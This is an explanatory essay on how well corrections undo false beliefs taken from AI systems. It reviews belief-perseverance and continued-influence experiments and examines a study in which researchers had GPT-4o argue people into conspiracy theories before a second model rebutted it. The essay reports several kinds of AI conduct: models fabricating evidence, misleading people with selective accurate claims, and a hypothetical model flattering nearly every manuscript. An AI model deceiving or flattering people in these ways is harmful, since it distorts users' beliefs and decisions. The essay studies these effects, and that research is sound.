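# Can later correction undo beliefs people took from an earlier AI system?

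## What it means to undo a belief

People take some false beliefs from AI systems. Those who build and use these systems often count on a later check to correct such beliefs, such as a label on the text, a fact-check, a second AI, or a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well corrections work by giving people a false claim, correcting it, and measuring what effect remained. In its 2025 consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and concluded that corrections generally reduce misperceptions without eliminating them. How much remains depends a good deal on what researchers measure and whom they compare.

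In a hypothetical case, Dana looks after the buildings of a small school and asks a chatbot why the basement is damp. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to predict text. It answers that groundwater is rising through the floor, which needs a waterproof membrane. In fact, a downpipe outside has split and rain is running down the wall. Dana pastes the answer into the maintenance file, next to quotes from two membrane firms. A second LLM condenses the file into a half-page summary for the school's governors, which ends with one question, which quote they should accept. Before the governors meet, a surveyor reviews the summary, inspects the basement, and finds the split pipe. She writes to Dana that groundwater has nothing to do with the damp.

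The chatbot here is the earlier system, meaning the AI system from which a person or a later model first took a claim, an attitude or a way of framing a question. The claim then passes through several handoffs, points where one model's output becomes input for another model or a person: from the chatbot to Dana, from the file to the second LLM, and from the summary to the surveyor. Her letter is a downstream correction, meaning anything that works against the first influence after it has occurred. She could easily have stayed at her desk, compared the two quotes and approved the cheaper one, which would have been automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against evidence one could check.

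### What an AI can leave behind

The simplest thing Dana can take from the chatbot is a factual belief, that groundwater causes the damp. Researchers usually measure such a belief by asking people how sure they are of it, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. If Dana still believes it after the surveyor has shown that the chatbot had no grounds for it, psychologists call this belief perseverance, which means that a belief persists after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Or Dana may accept the letter and be able to repeat what it says, but a month later blame a musty smell in the corridor on "the water under the floor". This is the continued influence effect, in which corrected information still affects a person's reasoning even when the person remembers the correction. Laboratories study the two effects with different tasks, and *Enhancing misinformation correction* follows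 this division. In the task for continued influence, people read about an unfolding event in instalments, learn that one detail was wrong, and then answer open questions about what happened.

A correction can undo a belief without erasing the memory of what was read. Dana will probably still remember reading about groundwater. In *Debriefing works*, a follow-up one week after an experiment with fake news stories, most of the memories that persisted were of events that participants said they did not believe had happened. Testing only what people remember would therefore overstate how much belief survives.

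An AI can also shift an attitude. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed an LLM to argue that a conspiracy theory was true in conversations with people who were unsure about it. Belief in the theory rose, and trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers then corrected the false claims and asked again about the theory but not about trust, so we don't know whether the correction changed trust. Dana might similarly come away with a better opinion of the chatbot, or with a habit of judgement, such as asking it about the next fault before going to look.

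Framing, the choice of what a question is about and which considerations count, is harder to identify and can mislead even when each statement is true. The governors' half page may give both firms' prices correctly and still draw everyone's attention away from the gutters. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to argue for the conspiracy theory using only accurate statements. An automated fact-check rated about 6% of its claims false, compared with 23% without that instruction, yet the conversations still raised belief by 4.6 points out of 100. Much of the effect came from selection and missing context, so a reviewer who checks a text sentence by sentence would find few errors.

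### What a correction can contain

Source disclosure tells people that material came from an AI, or that the AI was biased or unreliable, without answering its claims. The surveyor would have done this if she had written only, "An AI produced this diagnosis, and it is often wrong about buildings." Her actual letter is a content rebuttal, which answers the specific false claim with reasons and evidence, in this case a photograph of the pipe. A second AI or a human reviewer could deliver either message, so who delivers a correction and what it contains are separate choices.

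In psychology, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* makes a similar distinction between a retraction, which merely states that something was incorrect, and a refutation, which supplies an alternative explanation. It reports that refutations work better. A warning after the fact, which only alerts people that they have encountered misinformation, is closest to source disclosure. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, told some readers of a news story that a false detail was a lie, others that it was an honest mistake, and others only that it was false. They found no evidence that either explanation worked better than just saying the detail was false.

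Experiments often combine different kinds of correction. Costello and colleagues' participants first read that the AI might have used fabricated information, then talked with a second model that rebutted its claims. The result reflects both steps together, so we can't tell from it what the disclosure alone would have done.

### How much survives

To put a number on undoing, one needs three groups of comparable people and the same question for each. Let U be the average belief of people whom the AI misled and nobody corrected, C that of people whom it misled and somebody then corrected, and N that of people whom nobody misled. Then

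surviving share = (C − N) / (U − N).

The surviving share is the effect that remains after correction (C − N) divided by the false claim's original effect (U − N). Suppose people in Dana's position, asked how sure they are that groundwater is to blame, average U = 70 without a correction and C = 55 with one, while people who never consulted the chatbot average N = 40. The false answer added 30 points, of which 15 remain, so the surviving share is 15/30, or one half. N is well above zero because groundwater does cause damp in some basements and people will guess it unprompted. Because these figures are averages, a C of 55 might mean that everybody half believes the surveyor, or that half of them believe her completely and the rest ignore her.

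Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, ran these three groups with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Compared with the placebo group, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who read only the claims and 8.4 points higher among people who also read a standard debriefing. The surviving share is 8.4/14.3, or about 59%. This estimate is uncertain because the 5.9 points that the debriefing seems to have removed were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a companion test with claims about elections, the misinformation had no detectable effect on the sample as a whole, so U − N was too small for the share to be anything but noise.

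What a correction removed (U − C) and what survived it (C − N) are different quantities, and averaging them can make a correction that worked look useless. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, had pooled experiments on science misinformation and reported that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed this null result to pooling the two effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares it to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five still there and call the diet useless. Dana's numbers would also average to zero, because the 15 points removed and the 15 points surviving have opposite signs.

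Chan and Albarracin (2025) reply to critics that they never said corrections have no effect. They put the correction effect by itself at 0.39 standard deviations. Their pooled figure shows whether correction or misinformation has the stronger effect, with zero meaning the two are equal. The zero is defensible on that definition, but it doesn't measure how much a correction achieves. Their reply also explains why this literature rarely reports the share of a belief that survives correction. Calculating that share requires measuring both what the correction removed and what persisted. Only 28% of the experiments they reviewed measured both, while 45% measured only what was removed and 27% only what persisted.

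### Why a return to the starting point is not enough

Many experiments have no N and instead compare people with their own earlier answers. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the conversation with the misleading model raised belief by 13.6 points, the correction lowered it by 19.2, and participants finished 5.8 points below where they had begun. The researchers conclude that the correction more than undid the effect. That is right about where people ended up, but it does not show that the misleading conversation had no remaining effect.

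But a rebuttal contains arguments that would also have moved people who were never misled. In the basement example, suppose the surveyor's letter, with its photograph and moisture readings, lowers Dana's group to C = 40. That equals N, so the surviving share is zero. Now suppose a fourth group, who never saw the chatbot's answer, reads the same letter and falls from 40 to D = 25. Dana's group has read the same evidence but is still 15 points more inclined to blame groundwater. This gap, C − D, is the residual influence, the difference that remains after correction between people who were misled and comparable people who were not.

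Costello and colleagues' experiment includes a rough stand-in for D. Other participants, just as unsure at the start, talked to a model that argued against the theory from the outset, and they finished 12.1 points below their starting level. Those who had first heard the case in favour finished 5.8 points below theirs. The results show how people can end below their own baseline and still above where the counter-arguments alone might have taken them. The gap of about six points doesn't measure residual influence, though, because the two conversations used different instructions and different versions of the model.

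Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, compared four groups in their second experiment. One group read obscure false claims laid out like social media posts, one read fact-checks that repeated each claim with a red cross and the word FALSE, one read both, and one read neither. Participants then rated related statements, and their ratings gave a score from 0 to 10 for reasoning in line with the false claims. Some participants took this test immediately and others took it after a delay, but the group that read neither was tested only once.

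| What people saw | Score at once | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (N) | 5.01 | (same test) |
| False claims only (U) | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| False claims, then fact-checks (C) | 3.49 | 4.98 |
| Fact-checks only (D) | 3.65 | 4.99 |

The corrected group in the first column scored below N, but people who saw only the fact-checks scored almost as far below it, and C − D is only −0.16. A FALSE stamp with no argument lowered the score of people who had never seen the claims by more than a point, so nearly all of the fall below N is an effect the correction has on anyone. However, nobody had vouched for the claims, and U hardly differed from N at the immediate test, so there was little belief to undo.

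Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used news reports that gave a false cause, for example that black ice had delayed flights, and later denied it. In an immediate test, the denial lowered reliance on the false cause by 0.89 standard deviations among people who had read it and by 0.48 among people who had not. This time, people who read both the false cause and the denial (C) still relied on the false cause more than people who read only the denial (D), by 0.37 standard deviations. Comparing C only with people who read neither (N) would have overstated how fully the correction undid the belief.

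C − D can also miss a false belief, because a correction has to mention what it denies and may itself suggest the idea. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave people a story about a warehouse fire. Some read that a closet held paint and gas cylinders and later that it had been empty. Others read about the paint and cylinders only in the correction. Both groups blamed the paint and cylinders about equally often. C − D is then close to zero even though people in both groups blame the false cause, and detecting this requires a group that has read neither the claim nor its denial. The researchers left such a group out because they expected hardly anyone to think of paint unprompted. Answering both questions in one experiment requires all four groups.

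### Measuring at once and measuring later

Most of these readings were taken minutes after the correction, too soon to show belief regression, which is the drift of a corrected belief back towards its earlier level over time. In the right-hand column of the table, the corrected group rises from 3.49 immediately after the correction to 4.98 a week later. The people who saw only the fact-checks rose just as much, so C − D is still about zero. The rise therefore reflects the fading of the extra push that the fact-checks had given both groups, rather than the false claims having regained influence.

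The delay can also change whether researchers find residual influence. In the experiment by Prike and colleagues, the gap between C and D shrank from 0.37 standard deviations to 0.11 within a week and was no longer statistically significant. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) accordingly treats the time lag itself as an experimental treatment. The comparison groups need to be tested after the same delay. Over that week, reliance on the false causes rose even among people who had never read them. Prike and colleagues suggest this may be because the reports had faded from memory and the causes sounded plausible. Comparing the corrected readers' scores after a week with the other groups' scores from the first day would have made this general rise look like the return of the false claim.

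## Laboratory studies of retracted information

Psychologists were giving people false information and then retracting it decades before anyone could get it from a chatbot. In most of these studies, experimenters either give people a false test score and then admit they made it up, or give people a news story and then retract one of its details.

### False scores on a test

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) report two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants read pairs of suicide notes, one real and one invented, and tried to pick the real one. Few people know how good they are at this, so a score can easily give them an opinion. The experimenters told some participants that they had got 24 of 25 pairs right and others that they had got 10. Afterwards they explained that they had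 assigned the scores at random before the task. Then they asked the participants how well they thought they had really done.

Participants who had heard the high score still thought better of their ability than those who had heard the low one. This is the original form of belief perseverance. The experiment could detect it without a group that received no score, because the two false scores shift beliefs in opposite directions and a full correction would leave both groups with the same view of their ability. However, the gap alone doesn't show which group kept more of its false belief.

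Vanity cannot be the whole explanation, since people who were told they had failed kept their low opinion of themselves. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participants.

Psychologists call the explanation that the scores were false an outcome debriefing. In the second experiment, some participants instead received a process debriefing, which also described perseverance and told them that it might be happening to them. Ross and colleagues report that this generally removed people's mistaken views of themselves. They propose that people look for reasons as soon as they hear a score. Someone who hears that she did well may remember that friends confide in her. When the experimenter withdraws the score, that memory is still true and still seems to support the belief that she did well. A process debriefing draws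 attention to these reasons as well as withdrawing the score.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, examined whether the reasons people find for a belief help it survive correction. They gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Some participants had to write down why this might be so. The experimenters then revealed that the cases were fictitious. Beliefs about firefighters survived the disclosure, and the results suggested that working out an explanation helped sustain them.

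### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert contributed most to the news-story method with *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), which adapted a story about a fire from a 1988 experiment. Two of their earlier conference papers give the procedure and figures in detail.

In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) had 64 University of Michigan students read a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back. Most of the students read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Some of them read in the sixth message that this was wrong and the closet had been empty, while others did not read this correction until the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. All the students then wrote down what they remembered, did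 an unrelated task for ten minutes, and answered a questionnaire. It included ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions.

| Average per person | Never told of paint | Corrected at once | Corrected late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit carelessly stored paint and gas | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Direct references to the paint or gas as if present | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

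More than 90% of the corrected readers could report the correction, and the pattern was the same when the researchers excluded those who could not. Readers who knew the closet was empty still relied on its supposed contents in their reasoning, which is known as the continued influence effect.

Late corrections left no more influence behind than immediate ones. This counts against the idea that people draw conclusions from false information while they believe it and then fail to revise them all, because a late correction gives readers longer to draw those conclusions. Readers who were corrected immediately learned that there was no paint before they read about the features of the fire that paint might explain, and they still used paint to explain them.

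Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added a group that received no correction. This group averaged 3.88 inferences in line with the paint and gas, against 3.40 among people who read the correction and 1.13 among people who read about the paint only as stock in a shop across the street. If these are taken as U, C and N, the surviving share is 2.27/2.75, or 83%, and the small reduction from the correction was not statistically significant. Yet only 13% of all participants named the paint and gas when asked directly, in a recall test before the questionnaire, what was responsible for the fire. Many more used the materials to explain the smoke or the fumes than named them as the cause. An experiment with only the direct question would have found little belief to correct.

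Later attempts to repeat the result have found a smaller effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, translated the story into French and ran the experiment online with 44 people. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false claim about paint and gas. People who had read the claim and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 points out of 60. Those who had never read the claim gave it 15.8, about what an even spread would produce. The gap is 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

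An online rerun by Connor Desai and Reimers with 78 Americans also differed from the 1993 result, in that a plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint. They kept each message on the screen for at least ten seconds. Laurent and colleagues, discussing a companion experiment with the same rule, suggest that this may have made people read the correction more carefully than they would have at their own pace.

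### Why a withdrawn cause stays in use

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in readers' mental model of the event. In that model, the paint explains the oily smoke, the explosions and the fumes. Without it, nothing does, so when readers are asked about the event they fall back on the only cause that fits. If so, a false claim should persist when it explained part of the event, and a replacement cause should weaken it much more than a denial would.

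Johnson and Seifert used the shop across the street to test the first of these predictions. Of the people who read about it, 80% later remembered that it sold paint and gas cylinders, so the idea was available in memory, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. To test the second prediction, Johnson and Seifert gave 81 students a longer version of the story. Some read only a denial, and others also read a report that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which pointed to arson.

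| What people read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct references to paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, never any paint | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone had almost no effect. When people were also given arson as an alternative cause, they explained the fire almost as if they had never heard of the paint. But the last column shows that they still mentioned the paint or gas about three times each, so the new cause replaced the old one in their main explanation but not in the details.

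A second explanation is that readers store both the claim and its correction but sometimes fail to retrieve the correction. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering that there were none takes some effort. The high recall figures are consistent with this explanation, because a person who can state the correction when asked about it may not have thought of it a few questions earlier. If retrieval is the problem, corrections should work better when they are vivid or repeated, and less well when people are distracted or time has passed.

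Familiarity might also help false claims persist after correction, because people tend to judge a claim they have met before as more likely to be true. A correction usually has to repeat the claim, so it could make the claim feel truer, especially once people have forgotten that it was labeled false. The best-known evidence for this effect is an unpublished study in which people read a flyer of "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine and, half an hour later, misremembered many of the myths as facts. Ecker and colleagues used bare fact-checks of obscure claims to make the effect as likely as possible, and in one experiment they also gave readers a distracting task. Across three experiments and 1,718 people, those who saw only the corrections did not believe the claims more than people who had seen nothing. Familiarity may still help a false claim persist, but repeating the claim in a correction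 does not seem to make people believe it more.

Finally, readers may not believe the corrector. If a correction only denies the claim, readers don't learn why anyone reported paint in the first place, and Connor Desai and Reimers point out that they may then be unsure whether the second report is any better than the first. The warehouse story also gives them some reason to doubt the correction, because it describes explosions, which stationery doesn't usually cause. If distrust is the problem, a believable corrector or a good account of how the error arose should help. The evidence for this is mixed. People who believe a retraction less rely more on the false claim, but the claim also continues to influence people after retractions that readers rate as highly credible. In the 2022 experiments, which rewrote the background details of the fire so that they no longer pointed to paint, calling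 the false report a lie or a mistake did not reduce its influence any more than just calling it false.

### When some persistence is rational

If people trust a corrector only partly, they ought to keep some of the belief. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that there is a one in five chance of paint in a warehouse closet, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report then says that there was paint. She considers such a report four times as likely if there was paint as if there was none, so she multiplies her odds by four and reaches even odds, or 50%. A second report says that the closet was empty. She trusts this one less, and considers it only twice as likely if the closet was empty as if it was not. So she divides by two:

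odds after both reports = 1/4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 1/2.

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33%. Her belief rose from 20% to 50% and then fell to 33%, so the surviving share of the increase is 44%, even though she has forgotten nothing and made no error.

If she had trusted both reports equally, the second would have taken her back to 20%, and the surviving share would be zero. But a reader who saw only the correction would have odds of 1/4 ÷ 4 = 1/16, or a probability of about 6%. The gap between the two readers, C − D, is 14 points, though again neither has made a mistake. So a residual influence above zero doesn't by itself show that people have reasoned badly.

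This defence fails when the correction shows that the first report was never evidence. A score that an experimenter picks at random is as likely to go to a poor judge of suicide notes as to a good one, so it is not evidence of ability, and a participant who believes the debriefing should return to her original estimate. She might doubt the debriefing, since it comes from someone who has just admitted to deceiving her. But the process debriefing came from the same experimenters and worked better, which distrust alone does not easily explain. In the warehouse story, the same police investigator sends both messages, so a reader who takes the second as a withdrawal of the first has little reason to keep weighing them against each other.

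### Two pooled estimates that disagree

In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) combined 52 samples with a total of 6,878 participants. They analyzed the different comparisons separately instead of averaging them all together.

| Groups compared | What the difference measures | Pooled effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Misled, and never misled (U and N) | Effect of the false claim | 2.41 to 3.08 |
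| Misled, and misled then corrected (U and C) | Effect of the correction | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Misled then corrected, and never misled (C and N) | What survived | 0.75 to 1.06 |

These are very large effects by the standards of psychology, and between about a quarter and 45% of the original effect remained after correction. That range is rough because the rows draw on different sets of experiments, and subtracting the second row from the first gives a larger effect than the one in the third row. Persistence was stronger when people had come up with reasons for the false claim, as the firefighter experiment would suggest. More detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but also, oddly, with more persistence.

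Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure only the influence that remains after a correction. They estimated a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant. This is nominally the same quantity as the third row of the table, but it is seven to ten times smaller.

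The two meta-analyses probably differ largely because they included different experiments. In studies that use an invented story, the control group has little reason to mention the false cause, so even a few references to it from the corrected group produce a large gap. In studies of real-world claims, a good rebuttal can leave people believing the claim less than those who never heard it, and including these results lowers the average effect. None of these numbers is a safe forecast for a new setting, but both meta-analyses found that some effect of the false information usually remains after correction.

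### What makes a correction work better

Supplying another cause is the most highly regarded remedy, and the arson result shows why, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the online rerun by Connor Desai and Reimers, people who read about arson referred to the paint about as rarely as people who read only the denial. Those groups had 21 and 25 people, too few to determine whether the alternative had added anything. An alternative may matter most where a bare denial fails, and in that rerun the denial alone had already greatly reduced references to the paint. Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled results are consistent with the original experiment, since corrections worked better when they left people with a coherent account. Corrections also worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when that source was credible, when it had repeated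 the claim, or when some time had passed before the correction.

Reminding people of the false claim while correcting it also seems to help, contrary to the old advice to avoid repeating it. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students who read twelve pairs of short news reports. The first report in each pair gave a cause, for example that someone had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second report either did not correct this, said that investigators now blamed lightning, or gave the new cause and also recalled the arson report and said that the authorities had ruled it out. Readers scored 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone and 0.49 with the reminder as well, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores meant more reasoning in line with the first cause. They remembered that the story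 had changed in 53% of cases with the reminder and 32% without it.

Eye movements show that readers notice corrections as they read. They spent longer on second reports that contained a correction, even after adjusting for length, and less time on the closing lines unrelated to causes. They read slightly faster with the reminder, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the text was easier to follow.

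They also used the data to test the explanations. If continued influence comes from a failure to fit the correction together with the original claim, people with more working memory (the capacity to hold and handle information for a moment) should resist that influence better. In the experiment they did not, although better readers did. This is weak evidence against the mental-model account, because the two working-memory tests were unreliable, with split-half reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.35. The experiment also lacked a control group that had not read the first cause, so it could not measure how much influence survived the correction. One question asked whether the government should spend more on preventing arson, and a reader could agree while being sure that lightning started this fire.

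In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed advance warning about the continued influence effect reduced people's reliance on withdrawn information but did not end it. The warning was similar in content to a process debriefing, but people received it before the false claim instead of after.

The order of a correction's parts seems to matter much less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that began with the myth, began with the fact, or left the myth out. In the first experiment, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science and then one of these corrections. Their general beliefs about the climate were nearly the same across the three formats, at 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 on a five-point scale. People who read the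 myth first gave a lower estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet (77%, against 88% or 89% in the other two groups), but that was a single question. After four experiments, the researchers concluded that the format made little difference as long as the correction included the essential parts.

### The dispute over backfire

For some years many people believed that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. The claim comes mainly from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which students read a mock news article quoting President George W. Bush in words that suggested Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions also described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservative students who read this correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had had such weapons than those who did not. A correction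 about whether tax cuts raise government revenue also backfired, but one about stem cell research did not. In a second study with a reworded question, the Iraq correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole.

The idea was plausible because people who meet an unwelcome fact may argue against it in their heads and end up with more arguments for their view than they had before. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, set out a version of this reasoning, in which a correction provokes resistance if it threatens someone's identity or is too far from their existing position. They offer propositions for testing but no new data.

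Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested whether corrections backfire by strengthening the false belief. They studied more than 10,000 participants across 52 political issues, choosing polarised topics where backfire would be expected. They concluded that people generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. Nyhan (2021), in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepted that backfire is rare and considered other reasons why false beliefs last, including the fading of corrections over time. Motivated resistance may well weaken a correction, but there is little reason now to withhold one for fear that it will strengthen the error.

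### From an invented fire to a conversation with an AI

Using an invented story is a great advantage in this research because the experimenter knows that the correction is true. Participants have also never heard of the warehouse before, so the experimenter knows what they would think without the false claim. Neither is easy to arrange with the topics people actually ask chatbots about. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a person can understand and remember a correction and still reason from the claim it withdrew.

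These studies are a poor guide to how often people keep relying on retracted information after a conversation with an AI. Participants who read the booklet have no stake in the fire and cannot look anything up. They have to explain the explosions using only the messages, and may cite the gas cylinders because the story includes few other possible causes. Dana, who has a damp basement, can go outside and look at the downpipe, which should make her easier to correct than a participant in Michigan.

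Other differences may make Dana's belief harder to correct. She asked the question herself, and in a longer exchange she might have told the chatbot about the white marks on the wall and worked out with it how rising groundwater would produce them. Some of the reasons for her belief would then be her own. The firefighter experiment and the 2017 meta-analysis both suggest that beliefs are harder to dislodge when people have come up with reasons for them themselves. An AI's answer also tends to contain several linked claims and a view of what the problem is, whereas the booklet's correction only concerns what was in one closet.

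The false test scores may be the closer parallel when a chatbot judges a person rather than a building. Suppose it tells a man that his first novel is ready for publishers, and he later learns that the same model praises nearly every manuscript. The praise was then about as informative as a random score. By then, though, he may have reread the book and found a dozen good things in it, and the news about the model is not evidence against any of them. Telling him only about the model is an outcome debriefing, the kind after which people's impressions persisted in 1975, whereas a content rebuttal would have to examine the novel itself. Researchers have since tried debriefings on people whose AI writing assistant was biased.

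## Experiments that rebut an AI's false claims

Telling people that their AI writing assistant was biased did little to change the opinions they had formed with it, perhaps because it didn't address the assistant's arguments. Costello and colleagues tested a stronger correction, in which a second conversation rebutted the claims an LLM had used to move people towards believing a conspiracy theory.

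### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

The four studies had 3,996 American participants. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with an LLM, which argued for the theory with half the participants and against it with the rest.

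Study 1, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Study 2, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o, which complied just as readily. It tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In both studies, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence.

Participants first read an on-screen notice that the AI might have given false information, and had to answer questions to show they understood it. They then talked to a model that had the whole transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions behind it. The researchers told this model to pick out the specific false claims, correct each one in detail with verifiable facts, and cover all of them in its first message.

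One participant in Study 2 began 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence. By the end of that conversation the participant was 99% sure and was writing about standing up to people in power. The correcting model then explained what the trails really are, and the participant ended 10% sure.

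The averages moved much less than this, but in the same pattern.

| Change in belief, in points out of 100 | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| During the misleading conversation | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| During the correction that followed | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Start to finish, misled and then corrected | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Start to finish, only argued out of the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Gap between the last two groups | 6.3 | 9.7 |

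The claim that the correction "more than undid" the misleading conversation is based on the third row. Using the starting level in place of N, the surviving share in Study 1 would be −5.8/13.6, or −43%, because the rebuttal would also have lowered belief in people who were never misled.

The fourth row is the closest these studies come to D, people who get the correction without having been misled. People who first heard the case for the theory ended about 6 points higher than that group in Study 1 and about 10 points higher in Study 2. Those gaps equal nearly half of what the misleading conversation added in Study 1 and about four fifths in Study 2. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them, since the published margins of error imply ranges of roughly 4 to 9 points in Study 1 and 7 to 13 in Study 2.

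### How far to trust the gap

The comparison is rough, mainly because the two groups heard different arguments. The model that argued against the theory from the outset was only meant to talk the person out of it, and it could make things up to do so. In Study 1, the automated fact-check rated about 12% of its claims as false. The correcting model had the narrower task of fixing errors in a transcript. Participants could also end the corrective conversation after a single message, and they had already been through one long conversation by then. If people who had never been misled had talked to the correcting model instead, their belief might have fallen by less than 12 points, and the gap would be smaller.

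Another difference between the groups works the other way. The corrected group read a notice saying that the AI had misled them and answered questions about it, which made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to see on the next rating. The people who were only argued out of the theory had no such prompt, and their ratings might have dropped further with one.

The statistical models also differ, but this matters less. In Study 1, a rise of 13.6 points and a fall of 19.2 should leave people 5.6 points below where they started, and the reported figure is 5.8. In Study 2, the same calculation gives 3.5 points, and the reported figure is 3.2. These differences of a few tenths of a point can't explain a gap of six or ten points.

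Study 4 looks more promising because the researchers corrected both groups, but its design would not settle the question, and they report the final beliefs only in supplementary tables. The group that heard arguments against the theory also went through a correction, so it had two conversations that argued against the theory or corrected false claims, while the misled group had one. Any remaining gap between the groups could come from that extra conversation. The gap could also shrink because retracting the debunking model's own false claims might raise belief in the theory again.

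The missing group would talk to an LLM about something unrelated and then have the corrective conversation, with the correcting model working from the transcript of another person who had picked a similar theory. The researchers left out an unrelated-conversation group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among such people. That is a fair reason to omit N, but it leaves D unmeasured. For now, the gap is a sign that some influence probably survived, but it can't reliably show how much.

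### What the correction didn't cover

The rebuttal came straight after the misleading conversation, in a session that lasted less than half an hour on average, so nobody had time to repeat the theory to a friend or look for more support. Dana's groundwater diagnosis, by contrast, had been through several handoffs before the surveyor saw it. In the warehouse experiments, a late correction worked about as well as an early one, but it came only six messages later in a booklet.

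The correcting model also had access to exactly what the first model had said. The surveyor had only half a page, which didn't show which of the chatbot's arguments had convinced Dana. Because the researchers chose people who were unsure, the model didn't have to correct anyone who had believed the theory for years. So in most respects, the conditions were favourable for a correction.

In exploratory analyses of Study 1, the misleading conversation also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that had not come up in it. After the correction, the researchers asked only about the theory under discussion, so the final rating did not cover these other beliefs. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points after the misleading conversation, but it also rose by 0.37 points after the conversation that argued against the theory. This makes the first increase less worrying, because most of it seems to come from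 simply having an engaging conversation with an AI.

People also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because participants had picked theories they found half credible, so the misleading model agreed with them while the other model told them they were wrong. A corrector will usually also have to tell people they are wrong, and persuade them just after they have had a more agreeable conversation.

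Misleading people with true but selective statements, known as paltering, is a different problem. In Study 3, with 818 people, the instruction to use only accurate claims cut the misleading model's effect by about two thirds but barely reduced the debunking model's effect, which was still an 11-point drop in belief. Even in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 8 to 13 points on average, depending on the study. The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random within each study, so some of this rise may reflect theories that have more real evidence for them.

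Belief still fell considerably after the correction, even though the correcting model was told to find false claims and there were few to find. This suggests that the correction works largely as a new argument against the theory and doesn't depend on correcting particular sentences, which is encouraging for anyone who has to answer a misleading but accurate text.

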